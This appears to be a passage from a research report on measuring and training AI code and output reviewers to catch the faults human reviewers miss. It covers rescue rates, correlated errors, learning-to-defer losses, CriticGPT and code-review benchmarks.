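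Some comparisons are possible without knowing the total number of faults. In *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests*, van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof (2021) explain that a trial which verifies only positive results can't measure a test's sensitivity, but can estimate the ratio between two tests' sensitivities, because the unknown total cancels out. The same is true of rescue rates. If an organisation runs A and B on the outputs the person has passed, investigates all their flags, and finds 12 new faults with A and 24 with B, then B's rescue rate is twice A's, however many faults remain. That may be enough to choose between them.

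To estimate how many faults still get through, someone has to check a random sample of the outputs that both reviewers passed. The person and A both pass 873 outputs, 18 of them faulty, so a sample of 200 would contain about four faults. Scaling up gives an estimate of about 17, which is close, but an estimate based on so few faults is imprecise. In a longer queue with the same proportions, four faults in 200 would be compatible with a fault rate anywhere from 0.8% to 5%, so A's rescue rate could be as low as 21% or as high as 64%.

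A larger sample narrows the range of the estimate. Sampling more heavily from outputs the automated reviewer nearly flagged can also narrow it, as long as the evaluator corrects for the uneven sampling. The check of the sampled outputs must also be more thorough than the original review, or of a different kind, because repeating the same review would miss the same errors.

### Estimating the total from the overlap

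Capture-recapture is a way to estimate the number of undiscovered faults without checking anything further. Ecologists use it to count animals: they mark and release one catch, then see what share of a second catch carries marks. In a review, the person's finds are the marked animals and the automated reviewer's finds are the second catch. If the person finds $n_H$ faults, the machine finds $n_M$ and they share $m$, the estimated total is

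$$\hat{N}=\frac{n_H\times n_M}{m}$$

*Defect Management Strategies in Software Development* (2012) lists the same quantities among the usual measures for software inspection. If most of the known faults were each found by only one reviewer, many more probably remain, whereas a large overlap between reviewers' findings suggests that few do.

In the example, the true total is 100. The formula gives 70 × 80 / 68, or about 82, with A and 70 × 60 / 36, or about 117, with B. In effect, it estimates the person's recall as the share of the machine's finds that the person also found. A mostly finds what the person finds, so this share is too high (85%) and the estimated total is too low. With B, the share is too low (60%), so the estimated total is too high.

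The organisation would wrongly conclude that the person and A leave fewer faults unfound than the person and B. The person and A have found 82 faults between them, and the estimated number left is zero, when the true number is 18. The person and B have found 94, and the estimated number left is 23, when the true number is 6.

Real human and AI errors usually overlap, so capture-recapture will more often underestimate the total, and its result is best read as a rough minimum. A reviewer with A's recall would produce an estimate of 88 at the correlation of 0.41 that Shi and colleagues measured.

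Some versions of the method allow for differences in difficulty. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) classifies versions by whether they treat all bugs as equally easy to find and all testers as equally good at finding them. But *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four as the minimum number of inspectors for a suitable estimate. One person and one machine provide only three counts: errors found by the person only, by the machine only, and by both. These counts can't determine the total number of errors, each reviewer's recall and the correlation between the reviewers. Checking a random sample of the outputs that both passed provides an estimate of the missing count, the errors that both missed. Adding more AI reviewers may not help much, since their errors also tend to overlap.

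### Why separate reviewers fail together

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and the output is chosen by a vote among the versions. Engineers once hoped this would make critical software safer. The usual argument for it assumes that the versions fail independently. Some early experiments counted an output as correct whenever two versions agreed, so they could not have detected a mistake that both versions made.

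Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, instead checked the 27 versions from the earlier experiment against a separate, heavily tested program. Students at two universities had written the versions to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and each had passed 200 acceptance tests. In a million tests, 23 of the versions were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently.

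Versions from different universities also shared failures, and the shared mistakes tended to be subtle. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, but forgot that 180 degrees also counts.

Programs written by AI also fail together more often than expected. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same task to AI coding agents built on several companies' models, and 48 versions in three programming languages passed the acceptance tests. At least two versions failed together on 429 of a million tests, against 115 expected. Majority votes among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but one bad version caused more than half of all the failures, and the others could outvote it. Voting couldn't help when two of the three versions made the same mistake.

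Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why independent work doesn't produce independent failures. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of programmers whose version would fail on input $x$. Two programmers working separately both fail on that input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, this gives

$$P(\text{both fail})=\left(E[\theta]\right)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

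The first term is the joint failure rate expected if failures were independent. The second is the variance in difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

The same reasoning applies to reviewers. Suppose that 10% of reviewers miss each of 80 easy faults and 80% miss each of 20 hard ones. The average reviewer misses 24 faults. If misses were independent, two reviewers would both miss about 6 of the same faults. Instead, they both miss between 13 and 14 on average, even if they never communicate. The correlation between their misses is 0.43, close to what Shi and colleagues found between people and AI models.

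Eckhardt and Lee's formula assumes that both versions come from the same population of programmers. But different faults may be hard for a person and for a machine, in which case the extra term is the covariance between how hard faults are for the person and how hard they are for the machine. This covariance is negative if the machine does best where people do worst, as B does. A reviewer like B is possible in theory, but measurement is needed to tell whether a real reviewer is like B.

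### The paired-error audit

Amoei and colleagues propose a hospital audit that measures the overlap directly, by comparing the model's answers with diagnoses that clinicians recorded before seeing the model's answers. The model shouldn't see the clinician's answer first either. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which a model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, and in 3% when it answered first.

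The hospital chooses the reference standard in advance, and evaluators report the four cells separately for each kind of case. They then repeat the audit with clinicians using the model, because the first round shows only which errors the model could have prevented. Amoei and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
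| **Clinician right** | 845 | 60 |
| **Clinician wrong** | 80 | 15 |

The clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, or about 7 of 1,000. The audit found both wrong in 15 cases (1.5%), about twice as many. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that count, is 0.9% to 2.5%. The pair fails because the whole interval is above the proposed limit of 1.2 times the chance rate, or about 0.86%.

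Passing is much harder, because the whole interval has to lie below the limit. In 1,000 cases, that requires no more than two joint errors. A pair with independent errors averages seven, which explains the 3% pass rate mentioned earlier. In 20,000 cases, the same pair averages 142 or 143 joint errors and can have about 145 and still pass, so the pass rate rises to 60%. If the interval includes the limit, the hospital has to examine more cases or restrict how it uses the model. Amoei and colleagues also want a stricter limit for cases where a mistake could do serious harm, which are even rarer.

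The suggested limit seems too strict for most purposes. In the failing example, the model is right on 80 of the 95 cases the clinician gets wrong, a rescue rate of 84%, and their errors are only weakly correlated, at about 0.10. Few real pairs would do better on this test. Joint errors were about 1.7 times the chance rate in Shi and colleagues' data, and at least twice the chance rate in two of the three clinical studies described earlier. The rescue rate and the number of new errors the model would introduce are probably more useful to a hospital deciding whether to adopt it. A thousand cases are too few to establish independence, but enough to estimate this model's rescue rate at between about 76% and 90%.

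## How can a reviewer be trained on what people miss?

An organisation with a record of the faults its staff missed can use that record to train an automated reviewer as well as to choose one. The simplest way is to keep the usual training method but give more weight to the reviewer's errors on those cases.

### Weighting the cases people got wrong

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the model's verdicts get worse. Ordinary training counts every case equally, while a weighted loss multiplies each case by a weight:

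$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i\,\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the automated reviewer's verdict on output $x_i$, $y_i$ is the correct verdict, and $\ell$ measures how wrong $f(x_i)$ is. The weight $w_i$ is 1 if the human reviewer judged the case correctly, and a larger number $w$ if not.

In the example of 1,000 outputs, A and B each raise 45 false alarms. A also misses 2 faults that the person catches and 18 that the person misses, so its weighted error count is 47 + 18*w*. B misses 34 faults that the person catches and 6 that the person misses, so its count is 79 + 6*w*. With equal weights, A has 65 errors and B has 85. They tie when *w* is about 2.7, and any higher weight favours a reviewer like B.

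A higher weight can also produce more false alarms. Suppose 100 outputs look alike to the automated reviewer, 20 of them are faulty, and the person misses 10 of those. With equal weights, passing all 100 counts as 20 errors and flagging them all counts as 80, so the reviewer learns to pass them. Giving the 10 missed faults a weight of *w* raises the penalty for passing all 100 to 10 + 10*w*. Once *w* exceeds 7, flagging them all has the lower penalty, so the reviewer learns to do that instead. It then catches the 10 faults the person missed and raises 80 false alarms, but it is no better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones.

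This happens because the person in the example errs only on faulty outputs, so only faulty outputs get extra weight. Developers can prevent it by giving the same extra weight to sound outputs of the same kind. The weights then no longer change the verdict on those 100 outputs, but errors on them still count for more than errors elsewhere. That matters if the model can't get everything right and improves on some cases at the expense of others.

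Some of the extra weight is wasted on chance lapses. If 12 of a person's 30 misses are lapses, as in the earlier two-reading example, 40% of the weighted faults are no different from the ones that person caught. A better method is to have several people judge each case and weight it by the share who got it wrong.

### Learning to defer

Researchers have mostly studied a different arrangement, in which the model either judges a case or hands it to a person. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) called this "learning to defer", and Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) credit it with the first framework for the approach. Earlier methods gave the model a fixed penalty for each case it handed over, so it handed over whatever it was unsure about. Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed penalty with the person's error on that case. In their example, a model is bad at detecting melanomas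 without pigment, but if the doctor is even worse at it, the model should judge the case despite being unsure.

If $h(x)$ is the model's verdict, $m$ is the person's, and $r(x)$ is 1 when the model defers and 0 when it doesn't, the loss for the whole system is

$$L(h,r)=E\big[\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y]\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)=0]+\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)=1]\big]$$

Each $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, so the loss counts the model's errors on cases it keeps and the person's errors on cases it hands over.

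Madras and colleagues tested the idea on criminal reoffending and patient health data. They simulated the decision-makers because real decisions were hard to obtain. In one test, they made the decision-maker unreliable on one group of people by reversing its predictions with 30% probability. The model learned to defer to it less often on that group, and the best combinations of the two were more accurate than either alone.

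The system loss is hard to minimise directly because it jumps between 0 and 1. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a smoother substitute, known as a surrogate loss. They treat "defer" as one more class that the model can choose, written $\perp$, alongside the ordinary answers:

$$L_{CE}=-\log p_y(x)-\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log p_\perp(x)$$

The first term rewards the model for giving the correct answer a high probability $p_y$. The second rewards it for giving "defer" a high probability, but only on cases the person got right. Mozannar and Sontag proved that this loss is consistent, which means that minimising it without restrictions on the model gives the best possible rule. That rule is to defer when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. For example, if the person is right 90% of the time on some kind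 of case and the model's best answer is right 80% of the time, the model gives "defer" a probability of 0.9/1.9 (47%) and its best answer 0.8/1.9 (42%), so it defers.

This method needs to know only whether the person erred on a case, not what the person answered. Mozannar and Sontag used this to extend a small set of human verdicts. They trained a model on 5,000 images to predict when an average annotator would be wrong, then used its predictions to fill in the missing human data for another 50,000. The resulting system was right on 96.3% of test images, while the simulated annotator alone was right on about 95.2%. When they instead trained the classifier without regard to the annotator and compared its confidence with the annotator's, the system was right on 95.1%.

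Researchers are still extending the method. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) allows for a fixed penalty each time the model consults the person, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites work on multiple experts and on missing expert verdicts.

Deferral takes less work than second reading, in which both parties judge every case. But when a model defers, only one verdict counts, so a fault gets through if whoever judges the case misses it. If a coin toss decided who judged each of the 1,000 outputs, the person and A would catch 75 faults on average, and the person and B 65, compared with 82 and 94 when both judge every output. A perfect rule for dividing the cases would also reach 82 and 94, but it would require knowing in advance who would be right.

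### The objective for second reading

With second reading, a fault gets through only if both reviewers miss it, and the main cost of the automated reviewer is the time people spend on its false alarms. Training should therefore minimise

$$J=\text{joint misses}+c\times\text{false alarms}$$

where $c$ is the cost of a false alarm relative to a missed fault. If one missed fault is as bad as 20 false alarms, $c$ is 0.05. A then scores 18 + 2.25, or about 20, and B scores about 8. The person alone scores 30. A reviewer that flags everything has no joint misses but 900 false alarms and scores 45, which is worse than having no automated reviewer.

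This is also a weighted loss, with a weight of 1 on faults the person misses, $c$ on sound outputs, and 0 on faults the person catches. Sound outputs need some weight even though the person judges them correctly, because otherwise the reviewer could minimize the loss by flagging everything.

Giving no weight to the faults people catch is safe only if people properly check everything. Suppose a person properly reviews a randomly chosen share *s* of the outputs. A fault they would catch goes uncaught with probability 1 − *s*, so it should have that weight. Faults they would miss should therefore count 1/(1 − *s*) times as much as faults they would catch. If nobody reviews anything, this ratio is 1 and the objective is ordinary recall minus the penalty for false alarms. If people properly review 80% of outputs, the ratio is 5. If they review 62.5%, it is about 2.7, and A and B tie.

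The objective also gives a rule for when to flag. Let *p* be the probability that an output is faulty and *m* the share of such faults that people miss. Assuming people check everything, flagging is worthwhile when

$$p\,m>c\,(1-p)$$

For example, two outputs might each have a 20% chance of being faulty, with *c* still 0.05. If people miss 10% of faults like the first, the left side is 0.02 and the right side is 0.04, so the automated reviewer should pass it. If people miss 60% of faults like the second, the left side rises to 0.12, so the reviewer should flag it. The reviewer should flag the first kind when the chance of a fault exceeds 33%, and the second kind when it exceeds about 8%. An organisation can apply these thresholds to a reviewer it has already trained, as long as the reviewer's probabilities are reasonably accurate and *m* is known for each kind of fault.

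### Does training for the team work?

The best evidence that a model can learn to cover human errors comes from Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*. Their system either answers a case itself or pays a cost to ask a person, and in most of their experiments it then uses the person's answer. They compared two ways of building it. In the ordinary way, they trained the model for accuracy and then worked out when to ask. In joint training, they trained the model and the rule for asking together, using the loss

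$$\ell\big(y,\;q(x)\,h+(1-q(x))\,m(x)\big)+c\,q(x)$$

Here $q(x)$ is the tendency to ask the person, $h$ is the person's answer, $m(x)$ is the model's answer, and $c$ is now the penalty for asking. When $q$ is close to 1, the model's answer hardly affects the loss, so training concentrates on the cases the model must answer alone.

They tried this on two tasks with real human answers. One was classifying galaxies, with 10,000 training images and answers from volunteers. The other was detecting breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, with 127 slides that pathologists had judged under time pressure.

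On the lymph node slides, more than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing just 10% of the slides. The ordinary model was wrong on 29% of that group, and the jointly trained model on none. But the jointly trained model made more errors than the ordinary one on a group where the pathologists were almost perfect. Training on human misses should produce this shift, but the first group had only about 13 of the 127 slides, and Wilder and colleagues identified it by looking for structure in the errors they had recorded. The overall loss fell by only 2%.

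Gains were much larger with very simple models. The figures below are for the version of the system that estimates how much a human answer would help before asking for one. Loss combines errors with a penalty for asking, averaged over a range of penalties.

| Task | Network | Average reduction in loss from joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | One layer | 38.9% |
| Galaxies | Two layers, 50 hidden units | 9.0% |
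| Galaxies | Two layers, 100 hidden units | 8.9% |
| Lymph nodes | One layer | 4.5% |
| Lymph nodes | Two layers, 20 hidden units | 1.8% |
| Lymph nodes | Two layers, 50 hidden units | 0.03% |

Joint training also tended to help more when a missed cancer counted twice as much as a false alarm. This is encouraging for review work, where a missed fault usually does more harm than a false alarm.

Bansal and colleagues' results are weaker. Their main setting assumes that people are always right when working alone but save effort by accepting any recommendation with a stated confidence of at least 75%. The method therefore trains the AI to be right where people will accept its advice and lets it be wrong elsewhere.

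They tested two kinds of model on two artificial datasets and four real ones, covering credit, loans, reoffending and deaths in hospital. The team's expected benefit, calculated from the AI's own probabilities, was higher than with ordinary training in 10 of the 12 comparisons. But the benefit they measured from right and wrong decisions on test cases was lower in nine, including all eight on real data. The mismatch remained when they simplified the datasets and searched exhaustively for the best model, so poor optimisation wasn't the only cause. An organisation that tries this training should judge it by counting errors on new cases.

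On one of the credit datasets, the AI learned to give low confidence on every case, so the person always worked alone. This was right under the assumptions, because accepting the original AI's advice had a lower expected benefit than ignoring it.

Bansal and colleagues also considered reweighting the cases. In their setting, the important cases depend on the AI's confidence, which changes as it trains, and early attempts to update the weights repeatedly tended to oscillate. Weights based on errors people made without AI help don't have this problem during training. The problem could return if the organisation later retrains the reviewer on errors people make while using it.

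### Does it still help with large models?

Wilder and colleagues say simple models gain more because they have limited capacity, meaning they can't represent very complicated patterns. Such models have to make some errors, so it matters which ones. Mozannar and Sontag found the same in an artificial task with two groups of cases. No single straight line could separate the classes in both groups, and the simulated expert was good at one group. Ignoring the cases the expert got right made the system 6.4 percentage points more accurate than training the model separately. Giving those cases even half their usual weight in the loss removed the advantage, because training still fitted the model to both groups.

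A model large enough to fit all its training cases doesn't face this choice. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) found that weights affect a deep network early in training, but that this effect fades with further training if the network can separate the training cases correctly. Some common training techniques restored part of the effect. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explained this fading mathematically. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same fading in small image classifiers.

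None of these experiments involved a large language model writing critiques. Developers often fine-tune such models only briefly, and the weights on training examples might still matter then. But the evidence suggests that reweighting the same data will help today's models less than it helped a network with 50 hidden units.

In Shi and colleagues' data, large models still make many errors on the cases people get wrong, and lack of capacity may not be the reason. If the training labels came from people who overlooked a kind of fault, a bigger model will learn to overlook it more consistently. Correct labels for those faults, or more examples of them, would then help more than giving the existing examples a higher weight. Thresholds and tests based on human misses remain useful at any model size, because the rule for when to flag depends on what people miss, and a test set of human misses measures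 the rescue rate however the developers trained the model.

### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, OpenAI's attempt to train an automated reviewer on bugs that are hard to find. OpenAI built it from a GPT-4 model to help the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers. Given a question and an answer containing code, CriticGPT quotes parts of the answer and explains what is wrong with them.

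Most of its training data came from a process the researchers called tampering. A contractor took code written by ChatGPT, inserted a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had caught it in review. The contractor also checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers didn't strictly enforce this. The same contractor then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could more easily tell a good critique from one that only sounded good.

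The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse, even on natural bugs. The researchers suspect that contractors disagreed too much about which critique was better when they had no known bug to refer to.

At first the trained critic made few false claims but also left out real problems. McAleese and colleagues corrected this with a search procedure that makes the critic quote more passages. The procedure generates 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest sum of the reward model's score and a bonus for each passage quoted. A larger bonus gives longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also include more invented ones. Developers can therefore adjust this balance by changing the bonus, without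 retraining the critic, though the researchers did not know which balance was best for producing training data.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors, who had a median of five years' experience in Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. Raters preferred its critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to a person's 63% of the time.

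Other contractors wrote critiques starting from CriticGPT's draft. Raters preferred these critiques to those of people working alone 60% of the time, about as well as CriticGPT did by itself. The assisted critiques were more thorough than those of people working alone but no more thorough than CriticGPT's, which contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. The contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own.

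One experiment came close to measuring a rescue rate. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, they asked a person to look again with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second contractors who rated "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

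CriticGPT was therefore finding errors that the first reviewers had missed and a second reviewer would usually have missed too. Someone had to examine about four flagged answers for each confirmed problem, which is a reasonable amount of work if such problems matter. However, there was no reference standard for these answers, and some people may have lowered the rating because the critique was persuasive. The experiment also can't establish the rescue rate, because nobody determined how many "flawless" answers had problems that CriticGPT didn't report.

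Critiques from an early version of CriticGPT did not significantly help people judge solutions to difficult programming contest problems. The researchers generated many solutions, paired one that passed the tests with one that failed, and gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. These pairs contained the kind of convincing error that a second reviewer would ideally catch, but the critic couldn't spot the bugs either. Models are far better at programming now, so the result is weak evidence about current critics. It still shows that a critic can beat people on inserted bugs and fail on natural errors that people can't see.

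### Do inserted bugs resemble the ones people miss?

The bugs that matter most are natural ones that human reviewers miss, and neither of McAleese and colleagues' two test sets contained any known to be of that kind. A contractor had already caught the natural bugs, so they tend to be easy for people to find. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to find, but a person had invented them, and they differed from the errors ChatGPT makes.

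The tampering process also selected bugs that an AI critic missed rather than bugs that people missed, though they turned out to be hard for people as well. The same bugs are often hard for both people and models to catch, so this method will produce some that people miss. But it will leave out any fault that people overlook and the critic catches easily, and these are the faults where automated review could most easily help.

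Before the researchers added the search procedure, training improved CriticGPT more on inserted bugs than on natural ones, because it learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. The researchers suggest training a model to insert the bugs instead, which might produce errors closer to those that models make by themselves. To cover what human reviewers miss, it would be better still to show the altered code to reviewers who don't know about the bug and keep the examples they approve.

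### Separate models for agreeing and disagreeing

An automated reviewer that specialises in people's errors will often contradict them, and they may stop listening to it. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, argue that one model therefore cannot do everything well. In their account, people follow their own judgement when they feel confident and consider the AI's advice only when they are unsure. People's trust in the AI depends on how often it agrees with them when they feel confident. If it contradicts them in 20% of those cases, they follow its advice in only 80% of the cases where they are unsure.

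Amin and colleagues' solution is to train two models. The complementary model learns the correct answers, with more weight on cases where people are unsure. The aligned model learns to imitate people's answers, with more weight on cases where they are confident. For each case, the system shows the advice of whichever model is more confident. They tested this on photographs of everyday objects, which people usually recognise, and dog breeds, which people often confuse.

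| Advice from | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the team |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned model | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary model | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained for the team | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Both models, choosing by confidence | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The complementary model was almost nine points less accurate than the ordinary one, yet its team did slightly better. The people in these teams were simulated, using answers and confidence ratings from a small pilot study. The simulation assumed that contradiction reduces trust, so the results can't confirm that it does. The researchers also stopped training each model when it reached about human accuracy, so that the person could still contribute. The pair of models was right 82.6% of the time by itself, and adding the simulated person made it less accurate.

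The method looks unsuitable for catching missed faults. People who approve a faulty output often feel sure that it is sound, and in those cases the aligned model learns to agree with them. The model would then help preserve their trust by endorsing some of their worst mistakes. Raising fewer false alarms is a safer way to keep people's trust, because the reviewer doesn't have to hide disagreements that turn out to be justified.

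### Recent critics learn to match people

No work published in 2025 or 2026 appears to train a language-model critic specifically on cases that human raters got wrong. The closest is by Shi and colleagues, who trained a small predictor on records of when people and an AI model were right, but they used it to choose whose answer to use, not to find faults.

Several recent projects instead treat human critiques as the standard to reach. *EnGRICH* (2026) scores critics partly by how well they recover the points a person made. If the critic makes $a$ points, the person made $h$, and $M$ of them match, the score is

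$$F1=\frac{2M}{a+h}$$

Suppose the person made four points. A critic that makes the same four scores 1. If it also reports two real faults that the person missed, its score drops to 0.8. Training a critic on this score would teach it to leave out anything the person hadn't noticed.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also explores similarity to human critiques as a training signal, and compares this kind of score with precision and recall. Recall, the share of the person's points that the critic also makes, would at least not penalise the two extra faults, but it wouldn't reward them either.

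Other critics learn from models' errors, without human reviewers. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains a critic on another model's answers to mathematics problems. After the first of two training stages, the critic could detect an error and still give advice so poor that the revised answer was also wrong. A reviewer meant to catch errors people miss would face a similar difficulty, because it has to convince someone who has already approved the output.

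Nobody seems to have trained a reviewer on what people miss, perhaps because suitable data is scarce. In a queue like the example, where people miss 30 faults per 1,000 outputs, collecting 1,000 missed faults would require thoroughly rechecking more than 33,000 outputs. Mozannar and Sontag's method of predicting human errors from a smaller sample might reduce that number. Another source would be the "flawless" answers that people downgraded after reading CriticGPT's critiques, once someone had independently confirmed the faults. Each answer would come with an explanation of the error, but the data would include only faults that CriticGPT can already find.

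## In code review, do people and AI find different faults?

Software projects keep a record of each proposed change, the reviewers' comments on it and the bugs that people later had to fix. Researchers can use these records to find real faults that reviewers missed, so they don't need to plant any. Most studies, though, have used only the comments, checking whether an AI system makes the same ones.

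### Do AI reviewers repeat what people say?

GPT-4 Turbo missed most of the issues that people raised in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, the comparison with ChatGPT mentioned earlier. The study covers 447 comments in which human reviewers asked for an improvement, across 179 pull requests. The researchers gave the model the file each comment was about, along with the proposed change, and asked it to list any issues. It made the same recommendation as the person in 45 cases (10%). In another 58, it raised the same issue vaguely or suggested a different fix, bringing the total to 23%.

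The researchers also read 292 of the 1,189 ChatGPT comments that matched nothing a person had written, and felt able to judge 269 of them. They considered 115 meaningful (43%) and 68 not meaningful (25%). The rest were generic, such as requests to double-check the change. One meaningful comment described a bug that human reviewers of Certbot, a tool for managing website certificates, had let through. The code was supposed to shorten two lists of web domains if they grew too long, but it stored the shortened second list under the first one's name. Many other meaningful comments were less important, such as a suggestion to record more detail when an error occurs.

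ChatGPT raised fewer issues when it had more context. When the researchers supplied every file in the pull request and the files those depended on, it repeated only 4% of the human comments and approved 56% of the pull requests without raising anything, up from 4% with less context. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models.

A newer study, *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Wenhao Yang, He and Zhou, 2026), found even less overlap. It examined 2,870 pull requests that changed an instruction file, which tells coding agents how to behave in a project, for instance which commands to run. In 71.9% of these pull requests, no reviewer, human or AI, raised a substantive point about the change to the file. Often the pull request also included new code, and reviewers commented only on the code.

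The researchers then had three coding agents review 446 of these pull requests, in which people had raised 1,912 concerns that the researchers had checked. OpenCode also raised 3.9% of these concerns, Claude Code 3.2% and Codex 1.3%. Together they raised 6.9%. The missed concerns were not trivial, since the developers who wrote the changes had acted on 71% of those that all three agents missed.

These percentages are hard to interpret because neither study measured how often a second human reviewer would repeat the first one's comments. That figure might also be low. About a third of the human concerns were that something was missing from the file, and many others were that a rule shouldn't be there at all. Two competent people could easily name different omissions.

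The larger limitation, described earlier for human labels, is that both overlap scores cover only faults that people caught. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* acknowledges that agents got no credit for valid concerns that the human reviewers hadn't raised. It also reports that in 78% of the AI-written instruction files that both had reviewed, people caught something the AI had missed, but it doesn't report how often the AI caught something people had missed.

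Human answers can also go out of date. Two agents said that Java 25 was the latest long-term-support version of the programming language. The paper calls this a fabrication because the human reviewer had confirmed that the latest was Java 21. But Java 25 became a long-term-support version in September 2025, so the agents were probably right by the time the researchers ran them.

Low overlap is therefore good evidence that people contribute something the AI doesn't. To find out whether the AI also catches what people miss, researchers need to test it on bugs that got past human reviewers.

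### Bugs that got past review

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Chenyang Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRBugBench, a benchmark built from 1,000 bugs in 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had pointed out half of these bugs before the project merged the change into its main code. The other half were found after merging, and the researchers traced each one to the pull request that introduced it. Review agents, which can open other files and run commands, then reviewed the original changes without being told that they contained a bug.

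The best agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Its top five comments identified 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught in review and 64.2% of those that surfaced later. The second figure is close to a direct measurement of a rescue rate, because all of those bugs had passed whatever review the project carried out. The results per 1,000 bugs fill the four cells as follows.

| | Agent found the bug | Agent missed the bug |
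|---|---|---|
| **People caught it in review** | 398 | 102 |
| **People missed it in review** | 321 | 179 |

The agent and the human reviewers together found 82.1% of the bugs. The researchers chose 500 bugs for each row, so the table can't be used to judge how good the human reviewers were. It also leaves out any bug that nobody has discovered yet. Even so, the correlation between the agent's misses and the human reviewers' misses is only about 0.17, well below the 0.41 that Shi and colleagues measured on other kinds of work. The agent does worse on the bugs people missed than on the ones they caught, but it still finds enough of the missed bugs to add to the human review.

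We can also use these results to test this report's main question, which is whether scoring automated reviewers on the errors humans miss would change which one a team picks.

| Model | Found, of bugs people caught | Found, of bugs people missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.3% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% |
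| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% |

Comparing the models on all the bugs instead of only those people missed would rarely matter here. Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.6 Sol on all the bugs, while Sol leads on the bugs people missed, but only by 12 out of 500, which could be chance. Opus 5 is far ahead on both measures, and the weakest models are the weakest on both. Plain recall seems to be a good guide to the rescue rate among general-purpose models that nobody has tuned to find the bugs people miss.

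*CR-Bench-v2* traced later bug fixes back to the changes that caused the bugs, so all of its bugs had also escaped review. GPT-5 mini found 33.7% of them when it could revise its own review, almost the same as its 33.4% on the missed bugs in CRBugBench. The best systems in *CR-Bench-v2* found only about a third of the bugs, but they used older models than Opus 5.

### Where review agents fail

Chenyang Yang and colleagues also found that agents did worse on large changes and on changes that mixed code with tests or settings. The agents' odds of finding a bug were about half as high when the pull request was a bug fix, perhaps because they concentrated on whether the fix worked. The odds were 2.6 times higher when the bug was visible from the changed lines alone.

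This last condition matters for companies. The researchers built another 800 tasks from two very large private codebases, where the agents' performance dropped by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of those bugs were visible from the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. The difference in visibility explained only a fifth of the drop, so the agents may also not have known how the company's software was supposed to work.

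When agents missed a bug, they had usually opened the right file. They opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In one task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both stated what the code was meant to do. In another task, Opus 5 treated the faulty line as the correct example and checked the rest of the file against it. The same description could easily mislead a human reviewer, so agents probably help least with misses like these.

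The researchers report that people were better than agents at catching maintainability problems, which make code harder to change later, and worse at catching severe bugs and reliability bugs. Part of this difference may come from how the researchers collected the bugs. If reviewers miss a severe bug, somebody will probably run into it and report it, so the miss is counted. Missed maintainability problems often go unreported and never enter the data. The comparison therefore probably makes people look better at catching maintainability problems, and worse at catching severe bugs, than they are.

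### When people start from the AI's review

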